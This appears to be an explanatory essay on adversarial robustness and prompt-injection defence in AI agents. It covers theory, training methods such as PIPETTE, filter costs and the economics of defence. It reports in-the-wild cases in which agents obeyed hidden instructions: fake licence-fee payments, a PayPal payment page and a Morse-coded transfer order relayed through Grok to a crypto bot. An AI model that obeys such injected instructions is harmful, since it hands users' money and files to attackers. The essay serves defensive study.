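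Each example has a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and the classifier has to guess it from a list of numbers. The first number equals the label 95% of the time and is its opposite otherwise. The other $d$ numbers are weak clues, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. If $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03, the sign of a single weak clue matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

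To exceed 95% accuracy, a classifier therefore has to use the weak clues. An attacker who can shift every number by 0.06 can move the weak clues' average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, making a classifier that relies on them wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the first number, which is always $+1$ or $-1$.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier escapes this. If the dependable clue is right with probability $p$, and a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

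$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p = 0.95$, the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy ($\delta = 0.01$) can score at most 19% under attack, while one with 96% ordinary accuracy can score at most 76%.

Among 10,000 examples, the dependable clue is right in 9,500 and wrong in 500. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes 100 mistakes. Even if all of them fall among the 500 exceptions, it must still follow the weak clues in the other 400, or 80% of the exceptions. The attacker now alters the weak clues in the 9,500 normal cases so that each looks exactly like an exception with the opposite label. The classifier can't distinguish these from real exceptions, so it follows the weak clues in 80% of them too. It is therefore right in 1,900 of them, or 19% of all 10,000 examples.

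A classifier that looks only at the dependable clue scores 95% with or without an attack, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a simple type of classifier, ordinary training leads to more than 99% accuracy without an attack and less than 1% under attack, while adversarial training leads to 95% in both cases. More data would not help, because the goal of ordinary training is accuracy without an attack, and it already achieves that. In this task, resistance lowers ordinary accuracy by four or five percentage points.

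### Is the trade-off general?

The theorem implicitly assumes that no clue in the task is both dependable and nearly perfect, as Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge. If the dependable clue were right 99% of the time, the limit on accuracy under attack for a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy would also be 99%, and the conflict would disappear. Tsipras and colleagues add that even where an accurate and resistant classifier exists, today's networks may still rely on fragile patterns, like those Ilyas and colleagues later found in photographs, and would lose accuracy if training removed them.

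Some evidence from real classifiers fits the theorem. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that attackers could fool the more accurate ones with smaller changes to the images. On its fitted curve, the change an attacker needs shrinks by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The classifiers also differed in design, so the comparison can't show that higher accuracy made them easier to fool.

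*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) disputes that the trade-off is inherent in real images. In the common image collections, pictures with different labels differ by more than twice the change an attacker is allowed to make. In principle, a classifier could therefore give every altered picture the label of the nearest original and never be wrong. The paper attributes the lost accuracy to training methods that don't make the classifier's answers change smoothly enough, or that don't generalise well from the training pictures to new ones.

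This shows that a perfect classifier exists for those pictures, but not that anyone can find it. Still, how much accuracy is lost by training for resistance does seem to depend partly on the method. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports a training method that beat earlier ones on both clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. But turning up that method's setting for resistance still lowered accuracy on clean images.

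The effect of adversarial training on ordinary accuracy also depends on the amount of data. When Tsipras and colleagues used few training examples, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, because the altered images served as extra data. When they used the full datasets, it lowered ordinary accuracy. A developer with a small set of luggage scans might therefore lose less accuracy than one with millions, or even gain some.

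### A guarantee with a radius

Adversarial training leaves the developer unsure whether a better attack exists. Randomised smoothing removes that doubt for one kind of change. Instead of asking a classifier about a photograph once, the developer adds random noise to many copies, asks about each, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label gets a share $p_A$ of the votes, above one half, then no change shorter than

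$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the result. This is the distance to a flat boundary from the account of ordinary error. An attacker who wants to overturn the vote does best when the errors lie behind a flat wall, so the distance to such a wall is the least he could ever need.

If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.5$ and the winning label gets 99% of the votes, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33 \approx 1.16$. No future attack can alter the label with a change shorter than 1.16, whatever the attacker knows. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) guaranteed correct labels for 49% of ImageNet test photographs against every change shorter than 0.5.

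The guarantee has drawbacks. The classifier has to recognise noisy pictures, which lowers its accuracy on clean ones. The developer has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high confidence, and a good estimate can take 100,000 noisy copies of a single photograph.

The guarantee also doesn't cover any other kind of change, and its radius of 1.16 is small. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested classifiers on 224-by-224 photographs, changing each colour value by up to 4 levels out of 255. People barely notice such a change, but its length can reach about 6.1, five times the guaranteed radius. Turning the photograph slightly or putting a sticker on the object usually produces a much longer change. Packing a metal object beside a knife also changes the image too much for the guarantee to apply.

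*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* applies a similar idea to text with SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a prompt, alters random characters in each, and combines the model's responses. This can disrupt an attack that depends on an exact string of symbols. It should do less against an attacker who relies on meaning, because a persuasive email remains persuasive with a few spelling mistakes.

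### Most changes instead of all

The same thesis offers a way to pay less by asking for less. In adversarial training, one disastrous change among millions of harmless ones determines the loss on an image. Probabilistic robustness lets the developer ignore a small share $\rho$ of the changes. For each image, it replaces the maximum by the smallest number $u$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\big[\,L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) > u\,\big] \le \rho ,$$

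where the changes $\delta$ now arise at random. With $\rho = 0$ the developer is back, for practical purposes, at the worst case. With $\rho = 0.01$, training disregards the worst 1% of changes to each image. Developers who accept this can keep more ordinary accuracy, because they no longer distort the classifier's behaviour to fix a few extremely rare failures.

An attacker will look for those failures. Under the flat-boundary calculation, a classifier that withstands 99.9% of random noise samples on a 224-by-224 photograph still has an error close to that photograph, at a distance of no more than 1% of the noise's typical length.

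Smoothing turns the weaker property, resistance to random noise, into a small worst-case guarantee. If a classifier gives the same answer on 99.9% of noisy copies of an input, a vote over such copies provably keeps that answer under every change to the input up to $3.09\sigma$. The developer has to run the classifier many times to take the vote.

### When more attacks teach less

Developers of language-model agents usually train a second model to write prompt injections, because they have no defined set of permitted changes to search through, as there is for pixels in an image. They keep the injections that work and train the agent to ignore them. Collecting as many successful attacks as possible seems like a natural goal.

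*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set of injections by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, and attacked both copies with three methods not used in training. Under the most successful of these methods, the copy trained on PISmith's larger set did what the attacker wanted in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy.

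The larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the three other comparisons, which used a different training method, a different model or both. But those gaps were small, at 11 tasks against 10 and 8 against 6, and in the third comparison the larger collection did better by one task. Even the gap between 19 and 11 could be luck, since a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in ten if the two copies were equally resistant and the tasks independent. The results are good evidence that a larger collection of attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but much weaker evidence that it makes the defence worse.

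He and colleagues think that once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by repeating the trick on task after task. Both tools include a bonus for variety, but the bonus depends on wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool earned the bonus by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of rewordings of one trick may learn to resist little besides that trick.

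Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* advises buyers to ask a vendor how many distinct techniques its tests covered, since the number of successful attacks mainly reflects how much work the testers did.

### Rewarding new tricks

He and colleagues' own method, PIPETTE, changes what the attacking model earns a reward for. A language model first describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A statistical method then boils thousands of descriptions down to 32 basic tricks. For each new injection $d$, another model grades from 0 to 1 how well the known tricks explain it. Besides its reward for success, the attacker earns a bonus of

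$$r = \text{success}(d) \times \big(1 - \text{explained}(d)\big),$$

where success is 1 or 0. Rewording a known trick earns almost nothing, and so does a strange text that fails. The system updates its list of tricks every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't profit by going back to them.

The second half of PIPETTE trains the agent. Before each action, the agent has to check whether the material it has just read contains instructions, and whether the action it plans serves the user's request. During training, the developers know which text is the injection, so they can compare how likely each word of the agent's output would be if the agent were told to ignore that text and if it were told to obey it. They reward words that are more likely under the first instruction and penalize words that are more likely under the second. These word-by-word scores show where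 the agent went wrong, whereas a single pass or fail at the end gives the same failing grade to an agent that obeyed the attacker and one that stopped work out of caution.

The table compares PIPETTE with two other trained defences, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD. The fixed attacks covered 420 combinations of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo. The persistent attacker had up to 248 attempts at each of 40 combinations and rewrote the injections after seeing what the agent did.

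| Model | Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tasks hijacked by the persistent attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 13.5% | 7 of 40 |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 5 of 40 |
| | PIPETTE | 0.4% | 1 of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 17.7% | 28 of 40 |
| | SecOPD | 0.5% | 12 of 40 |
| | PIPETTE | 0.5% | 2 of 40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Its developer's own training | 47.3% | 37 of 40 |
| | PIPETTE | 2.2% | 4 of 40 |

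On Qwen3.6-27B, the fixed attacks showed no clear difference between SecOPD and PIPETTE, but the persistent attacker hijacked six times as many tasks under SecOPD as under PIPETTE. The percentages and the counts aren't directly comparable, because He and colleagues chose the 40 combinations from those that simple attacks had already broken on the unprotected Qwen3-4B.

The persistent attacker was also fairly weak. It ran on a model with only 4 billion weights and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE. Nasr et al., who devised this kind of search, broke Meta-SecAlign in 96% of cases, while this attacker broke it in only 5 of 40. The two teams may have tested models of different sizes, but the gap suggests that a stronger attacker would also succeed more often against PIPETTE. He et al. say that an attacker with a larger budget may do so. They also trained the agent only once, so nobody has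 yet trained a new attacker against the finished version, which is the test that the repaired Go programs failed.

PIPETTE reduced ordinary usefulness surprisingly little. One version of Llama-3.1-8B, given simpler training to copy recorded good behaviour, completed only 15 of 97 ordinary tasks, down from 39. With PIPETTE, the same model completed 40. Qwen3.6-27B went from 91 to 90 with PIPETTE, compared with 82 under SecOPD. Under persistent attack, however, PIPETTE reduced the number of users' tasks that Qwen3.6-27B completed from 39 to 36 out of 40. If these figures hold up in other tests, crude training caused much of the loss in usefulness that developers have accepted in exchange for resistance.

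### Fifty thousand honest users

A developer who doesn't want to retrain a model can put a filter in front of it. The filter's main drawback is false alarms. Because attacks are rare, even a very accurate filter can block far more honest users than attackers.

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are hostile. Its filter catches 99% of the hostile ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the honest ones:

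$$0.99 \times 100 = 99, \qquad\qquad 0.005 \times 9{,}999{,}900 \approx 50{,}000.$$

Only about one in 506 blocked requests is a real attack, and the rest come from honest users. Someone reviewing them would probably stop paying attention long before finding an attack. For half of the blocked requests to be hostile, the filter would have to wrongly block no more than about one honest request in 100,000.

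The first prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, refused too many harmless requests to be practical. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's automated tests. That version raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic for the successor.

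At these rates, 10 million requests would lead to about 38,000 refusals with the 2025 version and 5,000 with its successor. That is a large improvement, but if only 100 of the requests were hostile, the successor would still refuse about 50 honest users for each attacker. Whether this is too many depends on what the attack could do. Making 50 chemistry students rephrase a question is a small burden if it stops one person from making a weapon, but a large one if it stops someone from getting a rude poem.

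Part of the saving in compute came from checking traffic in stages. A first check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses more. In the worked example, the second check would handle 50,099 requests instead of 10 million. If it cleared 99% of the honest ones, only 500 honest users would be refused. However, it will probably make more mistakes on these requests than on ordinary traffic, because they are the ones that look hostile.

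Dividing a system into stages also gives the attacker an easier target. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a three-stage malware detector. It compares a program with known malware in hundredths of a second, then examines the code with a learned model, and runs only the doubtful programs in an isolated environment, which often takes several seconds. On ordinary programs, this greatly reduced computing for a marginal loss of accuracy. But a malicious program that looks harmless enough to the learned model never reaches the last stage. They found that the filtering widened the system's exposure to attack. They also used it to reduce the training data for the later models, which weakened resistance further.

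When an agent reads documents, a filter can harm the user even when it correctly detects an attack. PromptGuard, one of the filters He and colleagues tested, discards the whole document when it detects an injection, including whatever the user needed from it. Under one fixed attack on Qwen3-4B, it let only 1 of 420 attacks through, but the agent completed just 16% of users' tasks. Without any filter, the attacker succeeded 46% of the time, and the agent completed 32% of the tasks.

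### Does anything rule out complete resistance?

Some researchers argue that no training or filtering could make a language model completely resistant. Vassilev (2025), who works at NIST, bases his argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. He treats a chatbot's safeguards as a checker that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof. He shows that any such checker will fail to verify some true statement about a forbidden prompt, and concludes that any policy will let some hostile prompts through.

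The conclusion doesn't follow, because his proof is about the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than $n$", which concerns how far the text can be compressed, not whether it is hostile. A filter may be unable to prove that statement and still recognise the prompt as a request for bomb-making instructions. A chatbot that refuses every prompt is a simpler counterexample, since no prompt gets past it even though it can't prove anything about program lengths. A shop could use a slightly more useful chatbot that answers 500 approved questions about deliveries and refuses everything else.

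Vassilev also gives a version for real chatbots, which limit the length of prompts. Its proof includes a case where the statement about program lengths is false. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove the statement in that case as a limitation, but a sound checker should never prove a false statement.

His informal argument about ambiguity is stronger. He points out that a request to show how people break the encryption systems used by banks could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. If all three send the same words, a filter that sees only the words has to treat them alike. Tsipras and colleagues' task poses the same difficulty, because the attacker makes a normal case look exactly like an exception with the opposite label. Such a filter can't always serve every honest user and refuse every hostile one, but it could still refuse all three, and the bank could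 resolve the ambiguity by checking who is asking.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved parts, and proves that if training only makes the bad part rare, a long enough prompt can bring it back. Suppose the odds of the bad part are one in a million, and the attacker can write sentences that are twice as likely to come from it as from the good part. Each sentence doubles the odds, so after 20 sentences they are $2^{20}/10^6$, or about even. If the bad part were a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only ten more sentences.

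This proof is more directly relevant to real training than Vassilev's, because developers often suppress bad behaviour without removing it. It still assumes that the model behaves like such a mixture, that the attacker finds sentences that keep shifting the odds, and that nothing cuts the conversation short. It does not cover a model that never learned the behaviour, or a system like CaMeL, where ordinary software controls which actions are possible.

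Randomised smoothing already provides resistance to one kind of attack, so no sound argument could show that every kind of attack is impossible to resist. The arguments also don't establish how much effort a successful attack requires. Vassilev notes that his theorems don't show attackers how to find the prompts he believes exist, and he advises developers to keep searching for new ones and to update their safeguards as they find them.

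## When should designers aim for resistance?

Defending a system takes money and staff, and a filter can refuse fifty honest users for each attacker it stops, so designers have to decide which systems are worth defending. Bostrom and Yudkowsky start from the premise that a machine inherits the requirements of the social function it takes over. This clearly implies that luggage screening software should resist manipulation, but it is less helpful for software that does work nobody was previously employed to do.

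### The case for putting up with losses

In the comments under *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a reader who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy asked why lax security should count as a mistake. The reader wrote that identity thieves probably already have most people's card details, yet hardly anyone knows a person who lost more than $1,000, and banks can refund the money. Banks know roughly what fraud costs them each year, so they buy some precautions and turn down the more elaborate ones that security experts recommend. Losses a hundred times larger would put them out of business, but they think losses that large are unlikely. The reader added that if the experts were right, the financial system should be about to collapse.

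The last step needs more support, because a system can be vulnerable for years before anyone exploits it. The rest of the argument is sensible. A company that spends $5 million a year to prevent $1 million of fraud is wasting $4 million, and its customers will probably pay for it.

Another critic in the same discussion pointed to PayPal, which succeeded largely because it became good at fighting fraud, a problem its founders had not foreseen. This shows that even a company that handles money can sometimes add protection after it starts. But PayPal survived, and people are less likely to hear about companies that fraud destroyed early on.

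A reader who sided with Schneier replied that small holes might unexpectedly grow. The reader proposed looking at high-profile cases to judge how large the losses could get, and was not reassured by relaxed colleagues who had no incentive to worry. Yudkowsky's character Coral is more specific about when a company can safely wait. She asks whether the merchant drones carry only a limited part of the company's cash each day, whether the company could reimburse every customer if everything in transit disappeared, and whether someone checks paper receipts against the accounts daily. She also accounts for days when the drones trade far more than usual, because an attacker could cause one.

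Tolerating losses works while they stay small, visible and reversible. Card fraud mostly meets these conditions because many thieves each steal a little, each theft takes some work, and the bank can cancel a card or refund a customer. The steadiness of yearly fraud losses depends on all of this, so a bank shouldn't expect the same losses from a new AI system that pays out thousands of times an hour.

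### A hundred errors and one exploit

A hypothetical company uses an AI system to approve a million payments a year. The system wrongly approves 100 of them at random, at a loss of $100 each, so ordinary errors cost $10,000 a year. If preventing these errors would cost $50,000, the company should accept them.

Then someone discovers a kind of invoice that the system always approves. He submits it 5,000 times before anyone notices, and the company loses $500,000, fifty times what it loses to ordinary errors in a year. In the company's records, the system had been right 99.99% of the time, with no sign of this weakness.

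The expected yearly loss from such an exploit is roughly

$$E = q\,n\,k\,v\,(1-r),$$

where $q$ is the chance that someone finds and uses an exploit during the year, $n$ is how often it works on each copy of the system before someone stops it, and $k$ is the number of copies. The loss per use is $v$, and $r$ is the share of the losses that the company recovers. In the example, $E$ is $500,000 times $q$. At $q = 2\%$ the exploit costs as much on average as the ordinary errors, and at anything above 10% a defence that reliably prevented it for $50,000 a year would pay for itself.

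| Situation | Loss if someone finds the exploit |
|---|---|
| As described | $500,000 |
| Staff notice after 50 uses | $5,000 |
| The bank recovers 90% of the money | $50,000 |
| Twenty companies run the same system | $10 million |

If staff notice quickly, the loss is smaller than the loss from ordinary errors, so this company might benefit more from watching its payments closely than from making the model harder to fool. For a developer who supplies all twenty companies, however, a single $50,000 defence that protected every copy would pay for itself at $q = 0.5\%$.

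The formula is only a guide, because its terms affect one another. A thief will search longer for an exploit that works on twenty companies, which raises $q$. That term is also the hardest to estimate, since a company's past losses reflect only the exploits people have already found and used.

### A scanner, a film recommender and an email agent

The expected loss from manipulation is large when someone gains from the system's failure, attempts take little effort and can be repeated, one exploit works on every copy, and nobody can undo the harm.

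| Feature | Luggage scanner | Film recommender | Email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gains from the failure | Smugglers | Studios that want viewers | Thieves and dishonest competitors |
| Attempts are cheap and repeatable | At the checkpoint no, on a private copy yes | Yes, with fake accounts | Yes |
| One exploit works on every copy | Probably, if airports use the same software | Within one service | Probably, if users have the same assistant |
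| Nobody can undo the harm | True if a weapon reaches an aircraft | False | True once a thief has read a private file |

The features' effects multiply, so simply counting the features would be misleading. The film recommender has most of them, but the usual harm is that someone watches a dull film, so $v$ is close to zero. Its developers can delete fake accounts when they notice them and spend the rest of their budget on better recommendations. At the checkpoint, people who try to fool the scanner can be arrested, which keeps $n$ low, but a single success could kill everyone on an aircraft. The airport should aim for resistance even if it thinks an attack is very unlikely.

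Maria's email assistant has all four features, as would any similar assistant with access to private files. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on", because more capable models and more kinds of content keep giving attackers new things to try.

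Whether a system needs resistance can change when its use does. If the film service starts paying producers for each view, the recommender helps decide who gets money, and fake accounts become a way to steal it. Coral points out that it takes some security mindset to recognise software that could ruin a company by silently corrupting its data for a month. So it seems reasonable to ask every developer for a short written threat model, revised whenever the system gains a tool or a new kind of user. Only some developers will then need to make their systems resistant.

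Designers may not need resistance in every part of the system either. Coral demanded that the whole system withstand attack, and a critic pointed to Qubes, an operating system that runs programs in separate compartments. Its designers mainly have to get one program right, the one that keeps the compartments apart. Another reader replied that Qubes doesn't help if the flaw is in the program that handles the valuable data. In Maria's assistant, the part that decides where files go should have the strictest protection, far more than the part that corrects her spelling needs.

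The payment example also leaves out who bears the loss. A bank that refunds its customers has a reason to choose its precautions carefully. If a thief steals Maria's contracts, she loses them, and the assistant's developer may lose nothing. The developer could conclude that a defence isn't worth $50,000 even if its users would have gained far more than that in total. One commenter favoured Schneier's proposal to make software companies liable for such failures, which would make the developer take its users' losses into account.

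### Attacks outside the laboratory

Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on $q$, and until recently there was little evidence on how often people try to manipulate AI systems in ordinary use. The most careful count so far is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), who searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public archive of the web from October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Many matches came from harmless pages such as tutorials, so the team reviewed them all, partly by hand and partly in groups.

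They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one address in 124,000. Two other search tools brought the total to 15,387. An injection could have several aims, so the counts for each aim below add up to more than this total.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
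| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

Few of these injections are the work of thieves. In the web archive, the websites' own operators had written about four-fifths of them, often to keep automated visitors away. These still count as manipulation, but the operators may have a fair complaint. Defensive measures can also resemble attacks. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud had been sending agents prompts that sought data from the user's own machine, as part of its measures against abuse. The company says it will stop.

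Most of the injections on the web were also crude. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and the most common was a request for random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize 100 of the infected pages, each in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models followed it 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

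The low rate is partly a result of how the test was run. When the models received a page's full code, many runs failed because the page was too long, and the researchers caution against reading those failures as resistance. The rate also depends on the injections people happened to write, most of which a skilled attacker would consider poor. The search could miss disguised wording, text in other languages, and pages that show the injection only to AI agents. A web archive contains no private email, so the count doesn't measure how many hostile messages reach assistants like Maria's.

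Google searched the same public archive and reached a similar judgement. It found pranks, advertising, attempts to deter AI agents, and a small number of malicious injections, most of them unsophisticated. The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without the number of cases, we can't tell whether that growth was large. Google expects more attacks because agents can now do more for an attacker who controls them and attackers can automate their work.

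Security vendors report more alarming cases, though they also sell protection against them. One vendor, Forcepoint, found a web page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money (Help Net Security, *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, 2026). Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. By August, criminals were developing tools for these attacks, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

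Another vendor, Zscaler, found live websites that tried to make agents pay small fees in cryptocurrency. One offered a fake programming library and hid instructions for paying a "licence fee". In Zscaler's test, 4 of 26 models paid, as SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports. The attacker's account had received some money, but no payment matched the sum the website asked for, so there is no evidence that the trick worked on a real user. Zscaler suspects that the attackers kept the fees between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. If so, they were exploiting the policy of ignoring small losses, which is safe only if someone also tracks the total.

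Ox Security, also a vendor, examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, among the components Ox flagged as suspicious, prompt injection or tampered tool descriptions appeared in 22% of the servers that connect agents to tools and 26% of the "skills" (packaged instructions for agents). These figures don't show how likely a user is to install a bad component, or whether any of them caused harm.

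The clearest loss came in May 2026, when someone stole about $200,000 in cryptocurrency through Grok, xAI's chatbot. The attacker got Grok to decode a Morse code message and post the result publicly on X. The decoded text was a transfer order addressed to Bankrbot, a separate agent that handles cryptocurrency, and Bankrbot carried it out. A membership token in Grok's wallet had given it wider powers to move money. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* says the attacker sent the token there beforehand, while The Insider's Russian-language report *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* says he found it already there.

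The Insider adds that Bankr, the company behind the bot, had once blocked commands in Grok's replies but hadn't carried the block over to the bot's latest version. Bankr restored the block after the theft. One of its developers said that 80% of the money had come back, which would leave about $40,000 missing. Nobody could have counted on this recovery, because no bank can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer.

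People do therefore try to manipulate AI agents, but attempts on public web pages are rare and mostly crude. The known harm is small compared with ordinary payment fraud. Nobody knows how much harm goes unnoticed, and nobody appears to have published a reliable count of successful attacks, so a developer who has to estimate $q$ is still largely guessing. The guess matters little for the film recommender, where even a high $q$ would lead to little damage, but it matters a great deal for an agent with access to a bank account.

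### What the rules require

Lawmakers have partly decided for designers when to aim for resistance. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their use. In the text published by the European Commission, paragraph 4 covers faults and paragraph 5 covers attacks.

| | Paragraph 4 | Paragraph 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the trouble | Faults in the system or its surroundings, including those that arise from contact with people | Attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance |
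| Standard | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient", with measures appropriate to the circumstances and risks |
| Measures named | Backup and fail-safe plans, and controls on feedback loops | Measures against tampered training data, tampered components, deceptive inputs, breaches of confidentiality and model flaws |

The separation makes sense because a backup detector can help when the main one breaks down, but an object that fools the main detector may also fool the backup. Paragraph 5 also reflects the argument about tolerable losses, since it calls for measures that fit the risks rather than complete resistance.

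The wording leaves some gaps. Paragraph 5 refers to unauthorised third parties, which fits a stranger who hides instructions in an email. It is less clear whether the term covers an authorised user who jailbreaks the system. Another paragraph requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but it doesn't mention cybersecurity, although resistance is harder to measure.

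These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that, according to the National Law Review, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. High-risk systems in fields such as employment, education, biometrics and migration must comply from 2 December 2027. Those built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

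The recruiter whose model scores CVs will therefore have to meet paragraph 5 from December 2027. Airport security equipment comes under separate aviation rules, which have to take the Act's requirements into account. The film recommender and Maria's assistant aren't on the high-risk list, even though the assistant has all four features that make an exploit damaging. The list depends mainly on the field in which people use a system, and an assistant that reads a small company's mail doesn't fall under any listed field.

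In the United States, NIST makes a similar distinction in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. The framework lists "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient" separately among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It discusses robustness under "valid and reliable" and names deceptive inputs and tampered training data as concerns under "secure and resilient". A company that follows the framework has to consider both characteristics but decides for itself how much of each its system needs.

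NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks can help with that decision because it sorts them partly by the attacker's goal: to stop a system from working, make its output wrong, extract private information, or get it to do something its developer has forbidden. For Maria's assistant, examples would be a flood of messages that makes it useless, a slanted comparison of caterers, a stolen contract, and a jailbreak. She could recover from the flood within a day and check the comparison herself. If her developer can defend against only one of the four, it should probably be the theft of the contract.
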